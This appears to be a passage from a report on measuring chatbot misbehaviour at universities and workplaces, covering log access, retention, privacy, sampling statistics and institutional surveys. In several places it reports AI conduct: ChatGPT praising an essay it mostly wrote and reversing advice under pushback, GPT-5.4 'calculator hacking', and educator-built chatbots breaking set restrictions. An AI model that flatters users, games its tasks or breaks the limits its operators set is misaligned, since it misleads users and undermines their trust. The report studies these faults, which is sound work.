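Anthropic has also studied students, whom it identified by their university email addresses. The Decoder's *Students delegate higher-level thinking to AI, Anthropic study finds* reports that the company narrowed a million conversations from an 18-day period to 574,740 academic ones. Students used 39.8% of these to create something and 30.2% to analyze something. Some asked for answers to multiple-choice questions or for help getting text past a plagiarism checker. Computer science students made up 38.6% of users but 5.4% of US students, so the results don't represent a whole campus.

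In a later study, Anthropic (2025) looked at about 74,000 conversations from personal Free and Pro accounts in which university staff did teaching-related work. Grading made up only 7% of the conversations, but in nearly half of those the educator handed most of the task to Claude. This could be overreliance, especially since the 22 faculty members Anthropic surveyed at Northeastern University considered grading the task AI does worst. The conversations don't show whether the educators checked Claude's marks before students saw them.

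Both studies classify what people asked for, which is weak evidence of dependence. A student who asks Claude to write a paragraph may be avoiding the work or may want an example to compare with her own.

An outside study of six university courses had the same problem. In *AI in the Wild*, Karidi, Amir and Roll (2026) collected 2,078 chat logs from 821 students at the Technion in Israel, who received a little course credit for submitting them. About a fifth of the interactions concerned the student's own work, including requests to check a solution. Those exchanges would be a good place to look for sycophancy, but the researchers had GPT-5 mini label the purpose of the student's message, not the quality of the reply. They also didn't compare its labels with human ones. Students who rely heavily on AI may have been less willing to submit their logs.

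*Your Students Don't Use LLMs Like You Wish They Did* (2026) used GPT-5 to read 500 whole conversations between students and chatbots and estimate how far each student depended on the chatbot for an assignment. GPT-5 did significantly worse at this than human raters. Simpler measures were more informative. Students' messages were 36% to 96% shorter during assessments than at other times, and only 2% of conversations on an unrestricted chatbot were exploratory, compared with 15.5% on platforms that limited what the chatbot would do. Shorter messages may reflect a deadline as much as dependence, but a university could track them without using a model to infer students' motives.

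### Logs from companies and courses

Two vendors have analyzed large numbers of conversations from company workspaces. In *How Organizations Use AI*, Chatterji, Holtz and colleagues (2026) used software to sort 8.7 million ChatGPT Enterprise messages from 973 organizations by type of work. In *AI in the Enterprise*, Counts, Chen and colleagues (2026) did much the same with about 5.5 million sessions from M365 Copilot Chat, Microsoft's workplace assistant. In both studies, the researchers saw only aggregated results.

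Both studies cover who uses the products and for what. Neither reports how often the chatbot flattered anyone, made things up or gave harmful advice, and Microsoft's excludes educational institutions. Still, they show that a vendor can classify the content of business conversations at scale without employees reading it. OpenAI also linked the results to job titles and found that early-career workers sent many more messages than senior ones. The same method could show whether junior staff, who may be less able to spot a mistake, also get more flattery or more invented facts.

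Counts and colleagues estimate that about 10% of the use of Copilot Chat, a workplace chatbot, is personal, so an employer can't assume that the riskier subjects in the Claude studies come up only on private accounts.

The closest thing to a record of failures on campus is *EduWild* (Liu, Xiao and colleagues, 2026), a study of 900 conversations that students and other intended users had with 35 chatbots. College educators built the chatbots during a training program by writing instructions on Playlab, a nonprofit platform. Most of the chatbots ran on Claude. The researchers had the instructions, so they could judge whether each chatbot did what the educator wanted.

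Two researchers labeled 45 conversations by hand, and GPT-5.6 Sol, which agreed well with their final labels, classified the rest. The results were not flattering:

| Failure | Share of conversations |
|---|---|
| Skipped a step the educator required | 53.8% |
| Overloaded the user with information or questions | 37.1% |
| Broke a restriction the educator had set | 16.6% |
| Gave incorrect content | 10.1% |
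| Gave away the answer too early | 8.6% |

The educators had tested their chatbots first, but their test conversations lasted a median of only 1.3 minutes, compared with 3.2 minutes for the intended users. A chatbot that works well in a one-minute test with its creator may still fail to follow a lesson plan when a student strays from it.

The researchers then added further instructions to ten of the chatbots and tested them with 200 college students who were paid to play the intended users. The average number of targeted failures per conversation fell from 1.4 to 0.5. But the share of conversations in which the chatbots gave away answers early rose from 6.0% to 9.8%. An institution that fixes a fault found in its logs should therefore check whether the fix has made another fault worse.

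These figures come from a small, uneven sample, with five chatbots accounting for more than half of the conversations. The researchers had no separate category for sycophancy, although a chatbot that confirms a student's wrong answer would count as giving incorrect content. Each educator's chatbot was a separate small project, so the study can't show how a general-purpose chatbot behaves across a university.

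*Investigating Student Interaction Patterns with Large Language Model-Powered Course Assistants* (Liu, Hoang and colleagues, 2025) reports more positive results from computer science courses. The researchers sampled 200 conversations per course for people to label. Most of the assistant's replies were correct and helpful, and only a small share were wrong or unhelpful. But the researchers had developed the assistant themselves, and two of them worked for an AI company. They also judged usefulness more than teaching, and the chatbot asked a follow-up question in only about 11% of the conversations.

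### Three students and one account

Studies that sample single conversations can't follow one person from month to month. To do that, outsiders have to ask people for their full histories. *How Students (Really) Use ChatGPT* (Ammari, Chen and colleagues, 2025) collected them from 36 undergraduates. The journalist Jeremy Ettinghausen worked on a smaller scale and read everything himself. His Guardian article, *18 months. 12,000 questions. A whole lot of anxiety* (2025), describes the log of a ChatGPT Plus account that three students at a leading British university shared for a year and a half.

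About half of the conversations were academic. In one, a student named Joshua began by asking ChatGPT to fill gaps in a paragraph. After 103 prompts, ChatGPT had supplied the introduction, the conclusion and the references, and had assessed the essay against the university's marking criteria. When Joshua asked for feedback on the essay, ChatGPT called it "excellent: rich in insight, theoretically sophisticated, and structurally clear". Much of this praise was for text that ChatGPT had written.

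The other half ranged from recipes to mental health. Rohan used the account to research careers and write cover letters, and found an internship with its help. Nathaniel used ChatGPT as a therapist, asking about burnout, attention deficit disorder and his feelings of detachment. He also asked many questions about his result on the Myers-Briggs personality test, which psychologists widely regard as unreliable, and ChatGPT never suggested treating it with caution. Before a boxing match, it advised him to avoid caffeine, but when he asked whether it was sure, it said a small coffee could help.

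The coffee example is less damning than it looks, because a small coffee probably was fine, but the AI changed its mind without any new reason. Anthropic found that sycophancy is more common after pushback, which suggests that such reversals happen often enough to matter, even when a particular case is trivial.

The article doesn't report when each subject first appeared in the log, so it can't establish that coursework led to the personal questions. It does show how freely students move between the two when they have a chatbot. Any university that provides one for studying should also expect questions about health, relationships and money, though students may be more guarded in a workspace their university manages. Three male friends at one elite university are not a representative sample, and the judgments about flattery come from one reader.

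A classifier that rates each conversation separately could miss most of what makes Nathaniel's use worrying, because many of his questions look ordinary on their own. OpenAI says that recognizing risk that becomes clear only over time is a difficult, long-term challenge, partly because the signs can be spread across many messages.

### Whether people acted on the advice

Transcripts can show what people ask, how often a model gives a certain kind of reply and how a long conversation changes, but they rarely show what the person did next. Sharma and colleagues tried to find out by searching for statements such as "I regretted it instantly" or reports of steps the user had already taken. They found signs that users had adopted or acted on false beliefs in 0.048% of conversations, and signs that users had acted against their own values in 0.018%.

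These are probably underestimates, since most people who follow bad advice don't come back to tell the chatbot. People who had adopted a false belief usually still held it when the conversation ended, even though some had already ended relationships or lost money because of it. The researchers had only the users' accounts of these events and couldn't tell what would have happened without Claude.

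User ratings don't reliably identify risky conversations. In a separate sample of more than 500,000 user-rated conversations, those with a moderate or severe risk received a higher share of thumbs-up than average, as did those in which a user had already come to believe something false. Ratings fell well below average only when users showed signs, often by expressing regret, that they had acted or judged against their own values. OpenAI used the same kind of rating to train the GPT-4o update it withdrew in 2025.

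The share of rated conversations with a moderate or severe risk rose between late 2024 and late 2025, with a sharp increase around June 2025. New Claude models came out at about that time, but the researchers can't say whether the models caused the rise. People may have become more willing to confide in Claude, or a different group of users may have started leaving ratings.

Researchers have to ask the people involved to learn what happens after a conversation. Anthropic proposes to interview users some time after Claude has advised them. The students in *EduWild* used anonymous links without accounts, which protected their privacy but meant the researchers could not find out whether anyone had learned something incorrect.

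## Who can read an institution's chat logs, and what they could measure

Outside researchers have mostly had to ask students for their conversations, a few hundred or a few thousand at a time. A university that buys an enterprise tier can give itself access to conversations across its whole workspace, though the universities that publish their policies mostly promise not to look at them. How much a university could learn about the chatbot's misbehavior depends partly on those promises and partly on how many conversations it takes to detect rare events.

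### What the product allows

A content log stores the text of prompts and replies, while usage metadata show only who used a tool, when and how much. Administrators of ChatGPT Enterprise and ChatGPT Edu workspaces may be able to get both under OpenAI's *Service terms*, last updated on November 13, 2026. The customer decides whether anyone reads the chats and must obtain any consent this access requires from its users.

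The main route to the logs is the Compliance API, which lets a customer's own software fetch data from its workspace. OpenAI designed it for banks, hospitals and other regulated organizations that have to keep records, and also offered it to universities. At launch in July 2024, it covered conversations, uploaded files and the memories that ChatGPT keeps about each user, according to OpenAI's *New compliance and administrative tools for ChatGPT Enterprise* (2024).

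According to OpenAI's *Compliance API documentation*, a workspace owner creates a digital key and gives it permission to read conversation messages. Only owners can grant this permission, so a help desk employee with an ordinary administrator's account usually can't open a student's chats. The university's software then uses the key to download log files, which are available within minutes, or the university can connect a commercial product such as Relativity, which lawyers use to search large sets of documents. OpenAI records every request that uses a key, which would help if someone suspected an owner of prying.

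Some features look more private than they are. A student can lock a chat with a PIN, but the log still includes its messages. A temporary chat doesn't appear in the student's history, but eligible Enterprise customers can retrieve it for 30 days, according to OpenAI's *Temporary chat in ChatGPT*. That page doesn't mention Edu separately, but OpenAI's service terms use "Enterprise" for both products, so the same may be true of Edu chats. In Edu workspaces, the Compliance API also captures transcripts of meetings recorded with ChatGPT, according to OpenAI's *Enterprise compliance information for ChatGPT record mode*. Those transcripts may include people who have never used the chatbot.

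Older conversations can come under the university's control too. If a student opened a personal account with her university email address and the university later claims that email domain, its administrators may gain access to the data in her account, as OpenAI warns in *Data access for your managed ChatGPT account*. The University of Colorado lets people in this position merge the account into its workspace, delete their history or switch to a personal address. OpenAI advises keeping private activity in a personal account.

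### How long the text lasts

Ordinary chats stay in a user's account until the user deletes them or the workspace's retention policy removes them. An Edu customer can keep conversations indefinitely or for a fixed period, such as 90 or 180 days, according to OpenAI's *Data retention when a member is removed from a workspace*. With indefinite retention, a student's chats remain even after the university removes her from the workspace. Washington University's retention period for ChatGPT Edu is 18 months, according to WashU IT. Frankfurt School, a German business school, sets a maximum of 12 months in its July 2026 notice to students, *Data Protection Notice ChatGPT EDU*.

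When a student deletes a chat, it disappears from her account at once, and OpenAI normally erases it within 30 days, according to OpenAI's *Chat and file retention in ChatGPT*. But her university may have a copy. The compliance logs go back only 30 days, so OpenAI advises customers who want a longer record to download them continuously. The university's own rules determine how long it keeps the downloaded text.

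The 30-day limit also makes the chatbot harder to study. In June 2026, OpenAI removed an older way to retrieve conversations. A university that learns in May that the chatbot repeatedly gave bad advice the previous October probably can't recover those exchanges through the compliance system unless it was already downloading them. It would have to ask the students, who may still have them in their accounts.

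In Enterprise workspaces, some attachments that aren't in a user's library can expire sooner, after 48 hours. A researcher might then be able to read a chatbot's praise for a lab report but not the report itself.

### What universities choose to look at

California State University's *ChatGPT Edu FAQ* says that the university doesn't monitor individual conversations and collects only basic statistics on adoption. Monique Sendze, the chief information officer at its Chico campus, told the student newspaper, The Orion, that the university can access detailed data to meet legal obligations, investigate violations of policy or law, and protect its systems. She said it would notify the user unless doing so compromised an investigation or another substantial university interest. CSU's contract with OpenAI has separate terms for access to logs after a data breach.

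CU Boulder's *ChatGPT Edu* gives an unusually complete list of the metadata the campus collects, including each user's name, email address, department, message count and rank among all users by that count. The data cover a rolling 90-day window. Boulder tells users that its IT staff can't view individual conversations, but the University of Colorado system has the right to audit them in isolated cases. Both statements can be true, because an ordinary administrator can't read conversations unless a workspace owner grants permission.

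Other universities keep more discretion over when they can read chats. Carnegie Mellon University's *ChatGPT EDU End User License Agreement (EULA)* (2025) reserves the right to monitor usage to ensure compliance but doesn't specify whether "usage" includes the text of conversations. Washington University doesn't normally read chats but may need access for a lawsuit or an investigation. It also prohibits personal use of the workspace, such as asking the chatbot about a breakup. At Frankfurt School, employees get access only when they need it for tasks such as technical support or investigating a specific suspicion of misuse.

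Apart from technical support and security, these policies mostly allow access when someone suspects the user of misconduct or needs evidence for a legal matter. None mentions reading conversations to check whether the chatbot gave bad advice.

### The report that nobody had access

However, Ruiz and DiBenedetto (2025) reported in the September Mashable article *Colleges are giving students ChatGPT. Is it safe?* that, according to official statements, neither OpenAI nor university administrators had access to a student's chat history. They added that campuses didn't store or review the logs.

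However, the same Mashable article quoted Ed Clark, CSU's chief information officer, as saying that the university could request chat history in "the event of a legal matter", such as a police inquiry, so somebody must have been able to retrieve it. The product had already offered access for more than a year. *Scenario* (2024), a worksheet by the law firm Davis Wright Tremaine, quotes OpenAI's privacy page from around November 2024. In answer to a question about both Enterprise and Edu, OpenAI said that workspace administrators could access an audit log of conversations, and that its own authorized employees could access conversations in limited cases.

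OpenAI's documents didn't all agree, which may explain some of the confusion. *Compliance API for Enterprise Customers*, an undated help page, describes the interface as "only available to Enterprise customers". OpenAI's current documentation explicitly includes Edu, but a campus official who relied on the help page could reasonably have concluded that Edu customers had no access. It is unclear whether anyone at CSU had set up the interface by then. The Mashable report was probably right that nobody was routinely reading students' chats, but if it meant that nobody could read them, it was wrong.

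### The case for and against monitoring

Nobody routinely reads the logs, so no person is watching for signs of danger, such as a student asking about suicide methods. A university could watch for them, because it has counselors, knows who the student is and perhaps where she lives, and gets the logs quickly enough for somebody to intervene.

Clark told Mashable that CSU students had said they were worried about campuses reviewing their logs. At a meeting in October 2025, student representatives from every CSU campus raised concerns about how chatbot data is shared, CalMatters reported. They also complained that students accused of using AI to cheat were treated unfairly. These concerns are connected, because a chat log would be obvious evidence in a cheating case.

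Monitoring may also push students off the university's platform. Switching is easy because a personal account is free, and most CSU students who use ChatGPT already prefer the free version. A student who asks about depression on a personal account gives up the university's contractual protections, and the university can't notice from her chats that she needs help. The number of students who would switch is unknown.

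Reading the logs could also change a university's legal position. Laura Arango, a lawyer with experience of product liability cases, told Mashable that universities may bear some responsibility if a chatbot harms a student, depending on factors such as the training they provided and whether they added safety restrictions. A university that watched for crises and missed one might look worse in court than a university that had never promised to watch. But a court might also ask why a university with access to the warning signs chose not to look.

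Some safeguards don't require anyone on campus to read students' chats. CSU officials suggested that OpenAI show automatic pop-ups to users with "repeated patterns" of troubling behavior, and OpenAI said it would look into the idea. OpenAI now tells users that ChatGPT may draw on limited safety information from earlier conversations in rare, high-risk situations, even if they have turned memory off. Katie Hurley of the Jed Foundation, a suicide prevention nonprofit, wants any chatbot conversation about mental health to end with a handoff to a friend, a counselor or a crisis line.

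A university that refuses to monitor individual students could still measure how often its chatbot misbehaves by studying a sample of older conversations from people who agreed to have them studied. This work isn't urgent and mostly doesn't require names, whereas preventing a crisis requires someone to read messages quickly and know who wrote them.

### Student records and public records

The Family Educational Rights and Privacy Act (FERPA) generally prevents American universities that receive federal money from disclosing a student's education records without consent. Its exceptions include disclosures to staff with a legitimate educational interest and disclosures in health and safety emergencies. Colorado tells users that its duties under such laws are the same in ChatGPT Edu as elsewhere. Carnegie Mellon lets people enter FERPA-protected data into the chatbot, so a professor's chat log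 may contain the grades of students who never used it. Under a student-data agreement that OpenAI (2025) signed in December 2025, the customer is responsible for ensuring that its use of the product complies with the law.

Public universities also must answer public records requests. Under the Colorado Open Records Act, anyone can ask to see public employees' work-related records, and Colorado warns staff that these may include what they write in ChatGPT for university business. Student records are among the exceptions. The law applies whether or not anyone monitors the workspace, but monitoring can create new documents. A list of students whose messages a classifier flagged as suicidal would be far more sensitive than the scattered messages, and a court could order the university to hand it over even if the public had no right to see it.

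Frankfurt School must follow the EU's General Data Protection Regulation. Its notice rules out using chat data for profiling and states that sensitive categories of personal data need an additional legal justification. Health information is one of these categories, so a study of mental health conversations there would probably need more than a general notice about IT security.

### What usage metadata can measure

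Usage metadata provoke fewer objections, and universities already collect them. Administrators can download a report of how many messages each person sent in a given period and which models they used, according to OpenAI's *Workspace analytics for ChatGPT Enterprise and Edu*. If 30 students report invented references in a month, the university can use these data to check whether the model they used accounts for a larger share of complaints than of use.

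Metadata are much less useful for detecting overreliance. A student who sends 300 messages in the week before an exam may be working through practice problems or having ChatGPT write her coursework. Message counts can't show whether a chatbot flatters its users.

OpenAI's Task insights feature also sorts conversations by task and topic, and shows administrators only aggregated results. It is on by default, except in workspaces that store their data in the EU, and its breakdown by department leaves out groups with fewer than ten members. If OpenAI counted misbehavior the same way, a university might learn, for example, that 0.3% of replies to its engineering students contained invented facts, without anyone on campus reading a message. But OpenAI would be evaluating its own product, and the university would need to see some of the text to tell real cases from false alarms.

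### Finding a rare fault

False alarms would be a serious problem at CSU's scale. Clark told Mashable that people had activated more than 140,000 accounts and were averaging four interactions a day, or about 560,000 daily interactions in total. If each interaction produces one reply, and the chatbot has a fault that occurs at the rate OpenAI found for GPT-5.4's calculator hacking in real use (35.2 per 100,000 replies), the fault would occur about 197 times a day.

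A test of 1,000 prompts before purchase would probably miss it. If the university drew those prompts at random from the same traffic, the chance of seeing at least one case would be 1 − (1 − 0.000352)^1000, or about 30%. The university would need about 8,500 prompts for a 95% chance.

The figure of 197 a day is an illustration, not an estimate of what happened at CSU, because the 35.2 figure comes from consumer traffic in 2026 and Clark's figures are for CSU in September 2025. The rate might be higher on a campus where many people ask for help with calculations.

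The table applies the same calculation to other kinds of misbehavior, again using the consumer rates for GPT-5.4. The last column gives the number of replies needed to measure each rate to within about 20% of its true value, assuming the reviewers make no mistakes and the replies are independent.

| Misbehavior | Cases per 100,000 replies | Cases a day in 560,000 replies | Chance of seeing one in 1,000 | Replies needed to measure the rate |
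|---|---|---|---|---|
| Inventing facts | 322 | 1,803 | 96% | 30,000 |
| Calculator hacking | 35.2 | 197 | 30% | 270,000 |
| Emotional reliance | 32.1 | 180 | 27% | 300,000 |
| Reinforcing delusional beliefs | 5.2 | 29 | 5% | 1.8 million |

A small test is likely to catch invented facts but not the rarer problems. Finding those takes far more replies than people could read, so the university would need a classifier. Suppose a good one caught 90% of real cases (its sensitivity) and passed 99.9% of the replies without the problem (its specificity). Each day, it would flag about 177 of the 197 real cases and miss about 20. It would also wrongly flag about 560 of the other 559,803 replies, so 177 of its 737 flags, or 24%, would be correct.

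If the university knew the classifier's error rates exactly, it could still work out the true number by subtracting the 560 expected false alarms from the 737 flags and dividing the remaining 177 by 0.9, which gives 197. But a small mistake about specificity would make the estimate badly wrong. The same 737 flags would imply about 508 real cases a day if the classifier actually passed 99.95% of faultless replies, and about 10 if it passed 99.87%.

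Checking flags by hand gives a better estimate of the real number. If reviewers read a random 400 of the week's roughly 5,200 flags and confirmed 24%, the true share among all the flags would probably be between 20% and 28%. At five minutes per flag, this would take one person most of a working week. The reviewers would also need to estimate how many cases the classifier missed. They would have to read about 28,000 unflagged replies to find one missed case, so it would be more practical to mix known examples into the data and count how many the classifier caught.

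A similar calculation applies to a crisis monitor. At OpenAI's estimate of 0.05% of messages, 280 of the 560,000 daily messages would contain signs of suicidal thinking. The same classifier would catch 252 of them and raise about 560 false alarms. Together, that is about 37 flags a day at each of CSU's 22 campuses. Staff could plausibly read that many, but about two thirds would be false alarms, and the classifier would still miss 28 messages a day from people who might be in danger.

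### A study with students' consent

A university that wanted to measure misbehavior should probably start with a common kind. Anthropic classified 9% of Claude's personal guidance conversations as sycophantic. If flattery about coursework is about as frequent, researchers could read 1,000 conversations by hand and estimate its prevalence to within about a fifth of the true value. They could then use what they learned to build a classifier for rarer problems.

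The researchers would first need approval from the university's institutional review board, the committee that oversees research on people, and then permission from students. Required training would be a convenient time to ask. University of Colorado students must complete a training module before getting access to ChatGPT, according to Axios' *CU rolls out ChatGPT amid continuing concerns* (2026). CSU would need another way to ask, because only 0.7% of its students had completed its voluntary training by April 2026.

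The request should be separate from the terms of use, and refusing should not affect a student's access. It should tell students that their instructors and conduct officers will never see the data, and that they can withdraw from the study or hold back a particular conversation. CSU students can already choose to let OpenAI train on their data, as CalMatters found when it tested the settings. Agreeing to the study should not change that setting.

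Volunteers would probably supply enough replies. If 10% of CSU's 140,000 users agreed, they would receive about 56,000 replies a day, enough to measure calculator hacking in about five days. Replies to the same student tend to resemble each other, so the measurement would actually require somewhat more. It would be harder to tell whether the volunteers were typical, because students who depend heavily on the chatbot or use it to cheat may refuse. The university could use grouped metadata to compare the volunteers with everyone else by department and number of messages, then adjust the results. This wouldn't correct for volunteers who became more guarded because they knew researchers might read their chats.

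To collect the conversations, a workspace owner would create a key for a small data team with no role in student discipline. The key would probably cover the whole workspace, so before anyone could read the messages, the team's software should discard those from people who hadn't agreed. The team would need to download the logs at least every 30 days, and any attachments before they were deleted.

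The software would then remove names, email addresses and student numbers, and give each account a random code so that researchers could follow one student across a term. The remaining text can still identify people. If someone mentions being the only woman in a particular laboratory, anyone who knows the laboratory can tell who she is. The researchers should therefore keep the text on a secure system and publish no results for very small groups.

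The researchers could choose students at random and sample a few whole conversations from each, so that a handful of heavy users didn't dominate. They would need whole conversations because flattery often builds up over many messages. They could also add conversations about health and relationships, where sycophancy is more common, and give these less weight when calculating the overall rate.

Two people would read each conversation independently, using definitions fixed in advance. Instructors could help write the marking guide for questions from their own courses without seeing any student's chats. If the researchers later used a classifier, they should include a model from a different vendor.

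The university could also find out what happened after a chat, which vendors rarely can. Researchers could ask students, with their permission, a few weeks later whether they had followed the chatbot's advice and how it had turned out. They could also compare the chatbot's praise for a piece of coursework with the grade it received. Someone outside the research team would have to keep the list matching codes to students.

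The team would need to decide in advance when somebody could use that list to identify a student who seemed to be in danger, and whom to contact. The consent form should explain this procedure and warn students that a researcher might not read their messages for weeks, if at all, so nobody should treat the study as a way to ask for help.

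## Surveys and pilot reports from institutions

Most of what institutions have published about their own chatbot deployments comes from surveys, which are easier to do than studies of conversations and don't require access to anyone's logs. The surveys show fairly well how far use has spread and how people feel about it. They contain little about harmful advice or sycophancy, mostly because the questions didn't cover them.

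### California State's survey of 94,000 people

In fall 2025, researchers at San Diego State University surveyed the whole California State University (CSU) system about AI. *Ahead of the Curve* (California State University, 2026) summarizes the answers of 94,060 people: 80,626 students, 6,085 faculty and 7,349 staff. According to a release quoted in *New Report From California State University (CSU)* (Price, 2026), CSU invited more than 470,000 students and 61,000 faculty and staff, so about 18% responded.

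San Diego State University's *AI Survey* reports a 38% response rate on the university's own campus. That campus supplied about 17% of all responses but had only about 8% of the people CSU invited. It had already surveyed its students about AI twice and requires first-year students to earn a credential in using AI, so the systemwide averages may lean toward people who have thought about AI more than most. David Goldberg, one of the survey's authors, told NPR that the respondents represented different fields and demographic groups fairly well, but that nobody knows the opinions of the people who didn't respond.

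The survey centered on 34 statements, which CSU East Bay's *CSU AI Survey* lists in full. Respondents rated each on a six-point scale from "strongly disagree" to "strongly agree", with no neutral option. The headline percentages generally count anyone who agreed even somewhat. Among students, 64% thought AI had positively affected their learning, and about 35% thought it had negatively affected it. Faculty were more divided, with 56% reporting a positive effect on their teaching and research and 52% a negative one. Positive and negative effects were separate statements, so people could agree with both.

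The survey's most reassuring result is that 88% of students, 94% of staff and 97% of faculty considered it necessary to verify what AI produces. CSU's summary also presents the last figure as the share of faculty who "say they verify AI output", but the question was whether verification is necessary, and people can believe that without doing it. At CSU East Bay, which published the full distribution of answers for its students, faculty and staff combined, 89% thought verification was necessary and about 28% were comfortable submitting a prompt to an AI and turning in the answer, so at least 17% agreed with both statements. Some of them may check the answer before they turn it in, but the survey can't show how many.

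Distrust of AI doesn't seem to stop people from using it. About 63% of CSU East Bay's respondents disagreed with the statement "I trust AI algorithms to provide accurate information", yet more than half regularly used AI in their studies.

None of the 34 statements concerns dependence. The closest is about negative effects on learning, but a student could agree with it because she had stopped writing her own essays, because her classmates had, or because a professor had wrongly accused her of cheating. Interviews are more informative. Zoie Lam, a political science student at San Diego State, uses AI to help with essays and to summarize her reading. "I'm too reliant or dependent on it," she said in KPBS's *Survey finds widespread use, mixed feelings about AI* (2026), adding that she knew this and still used it. The computer science student who told NPR she was using AI as a crutch said that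 trying to learn the basics with it had kept her from learning them.

Some students feel they have little choice. Piedmont Exedra's *Cal State students widely use AI but they mistrust the results* (2026) quotes a computer science major who didn't want to use AI but feared falling behind in a "stupid job market". Warning such students about overreliance is unlikely to change much.

The Los Angeles Times' *A $17-million bet brought ChatGPT to CSU campuses* points out that the survey also covered AI in general. The typical respondent used three AI tools, and most students who used ChatGPT used the free version. A complaint about accuracy may therefore be about Grammarly or a personal ChatGPT account, so CSU can't treat the results as a review of the product it bought.

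The survey is much stronger as a record of who uses AI. Ninety-five percent of respondents had used at least one AI tool, and regular use differed by no more than five percentage points between racial and ethnic groups. About 68% of staff got access to AI tools through their institution, compared with about a quarter of students. If CSU studied the logs of its ChatGPT workspaces, it would probably get a much more complete picture of its staff than of its students.

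### What the student association wanted to know

The Cal State Student Association, the systemwide student government group, published its own assessment about five weeks before the survey results came out. *CSU Students’ Response to the CSU AI Initiative* (2026) draws on early survey data and on discussions among student representatives from each campus.

According to the association, students prefer the free version of ChatGPT to the university's because they fear being monitored. This is plausible, since 83.5% of students in the survey worried about AI's effect on personal privacy. But the survey had no question about why students chose one version over the other, and the association also reports that many didn't know ChatGPT Edu was available to them. Plenty of students may have just kept the account they already had.

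The association's questions about harm are more specific than anything in the survey. It asked how CSU would protect students who tell a chatbot about mental health problems or receive an unsafe reply, whether there was an effective way to report harmful content, and how the university could respond without violating privacy. The paper describes no particular cases, so it isn't evidence that unsafe replies were common, but it suggests that a year into the contract, the students' representatives didn't know where students should report them.

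The association also worries that overreliance could erode critical thinking. To show that students and faculty differ on this, it notes that 80% of students were uncomfortable turning in an AI-generated answer as their own, while 72% of faculty were comfortable doing so. The faculty figure is hard to reconcile with their near-unanimous view that AI output needs checking. The two groups may have had different tasks in mind, because at least one other survey statement was about schoolwork for students and about their jobs for faculty. A professor who sends out a reminder written by ChatGPT isn't relying on it in the same way as a student who hands in an essay it wrote.

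### Virginia Tech's pilot

Virginia Tech tried ChatGPT Edu on a small group before deciding what to invest in. *ChatGPT Edu Pilot* (Duckett, Clark and colleagues, 2025) covers 480 full-time employees and graduate assistants who had applied and completed a 30-minute training. The pilot launched on January 16, 2025, and the evaluation survey opened on April 25, with an 86% response rate, far higher than CSU's. After removing people who hadn't logged in or had used the wrong account, the team analyzed 405 survey responses and usage data for 425 participants.

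Ninety-eight percent of participants found that ChatGPT Edu helped them finish tasks faster, 95% that it helped improve the quality of their work, and 77% that it saved them at least an hour a week. But 94% had used ChatGPT before they applied, and the team acknowledges that good earlier experiences may have drawn them to the pilot. The median participant sent 11 messages a week, while the mean was 34 because a small group of very heavy users raised it. About 45% said they used the chatbot at least daily, which the team couldn't check because OpenAI supplied only weekly data.

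When the team asked for the biggest drawback, 31% named inaccurate answers. Several of them complained that checking and correcting the output used up some of the time it had saved. Another 9% named the effort of writing good prompts, and 6% worried about dependency and losing skills.

The last figure, 6%, is the share of people who named dependence as a concern. It doesn't measure how many had become dependent, since some were describing a general risk and not their own experience. The true share of people with each concern is probably higher, because someone who worried about both errors and dependence might have named only the errors.

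One participant wrote, "I find myself turning to it to do things that I'm fully capable of". Asking people about this works better than reading their logs, because only they know whether they could easily have done the task themselves. But feeling that they are losing a skill doesn't prove that they have lost it. To find out, the university would have to test them without the chatbot.

### Copilot in the British government

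Microsoft 365 Copilot is an AI assistant built into office programs such as Word, Excel and Teams. The UK government gave licenses for it to 20,000 employees for three months from September 30, 2024. They reported saving an average of 26 minutes a day, but the trial had no comparison group. Two of the departments that took part published their own evaluations.

The Department for Business and Trade's *The Evaluation of the M365 Copilot Pilot* (2025) covers 1,000 licenses from October to December 2024. About 70% went to volunteers and the rest to randomly chosen staff. The department asked everyone to record each task they used Copilot for in a diary for a week, and received 300 usable diaries. About 72% of the people who submitted these were satisfied with Copilot, and fewer than 1% were dissatisfied.

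The diary also included an unusually direct question, asking whether people had encountered "any false or misleading information presented as fact". Twenty-two percent had, 43% had not, 11% didn't know, and most of the rest didn't answer. The department admits that it can't tell whether people skipped the question because they hadn't noticed errors, had forgotten them or didn't want to answer. The 43% who answered no may also include people who saw false statements and believed them.

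The data on checking are similarly hard to interpret. Copilot reduced the time people spent checking for 51% of the emails they wrote with it, but increased it for 30% of slide presentations. Faster checking could mean that Copilot's emails had fewer mistakes or that people trusted them too readily.

The department then watched people work and marked the results, which none of the other institutions did. Six Copilot users and five colleagues without it completed short tasks, and an analyst scored the output without knowing who had used Copilot. The accuracy scores run from 1 to 5.

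| Task | Accuracy with Copilot | Accuracy without | Minutes with Copilot | Minutes without |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Summarizing reports | 4.0 | 2.5 | 13 | 42 |
| Writing emails | 4.3 | 4.0 | 8 | 8 |
| Analyzing data in Excel | 1.5 | 2.7 | 25 | 21 |
| Making PowerPoint slides | 1.5 | 5.0 | 11 | 19 |

Copilot users did better on summaries and much worse on slides. In the observed Excel test, they were slower and less accurate. This result matters most for judging surveys because it contradicts the diaries, in which people estimated that Copilot saved them an average of 0.6 hours on each data analysis task and were satisfied with it in at least 74% of cases.

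Only eleven people took part, so a difference in skill could easily explain some of this, and the department treats the results as supplementary. The results are still a good reason to doubt that satisfied users would notice a tool's mistakes.

The Department for Work and Pensions' *An Evaluation of DWP’s Microsoft 365 Copilot Trial* (2026) is larger but relies entirely on self-reports. The trial ran from October 2024 to March 2025, with 3,549 licenses for office staff and none for frontline staff such as those at job centers. The department surveyed 1,716 users and compared them with 2,535 employees who didn't have Copilot. After adjusting for differences such as grade, age and type of job, it estimated that Copilot saved 19 minutes a day. The estimate was 11 minutes before the department also adjusted for how interested people were in AI. Since that one adjustment changed the estimate so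 much, adjusting for other differences the department didn't consider might change it again.

Among users, 95% were at least somewhat satisfied, and 85% rated the accuracy of Copilot's meeting notes as good or very good, but nobody checked the notes against a recording. Someone who attended a meeting can judge the notes reasonably well, but a colleague who reads them because they missed it can't. A few users found that checking the output took so long that they might as well have done the task by hand.

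The department lists several weaknesses in its own study, including acquiescence bias, people's tendency to agree with statements or answer positively whatever they think. The licenses also went to volunteers and people nominated by colleagues, and the study had no pre-trial survey for comparison. These British results, like Virginia Tech's, come from models that are at least a year and a half old. They are more useful for showing how well people judge a chatbot's work than for estimating how often current products make mistakes.

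### Students who use chatbots for mental health

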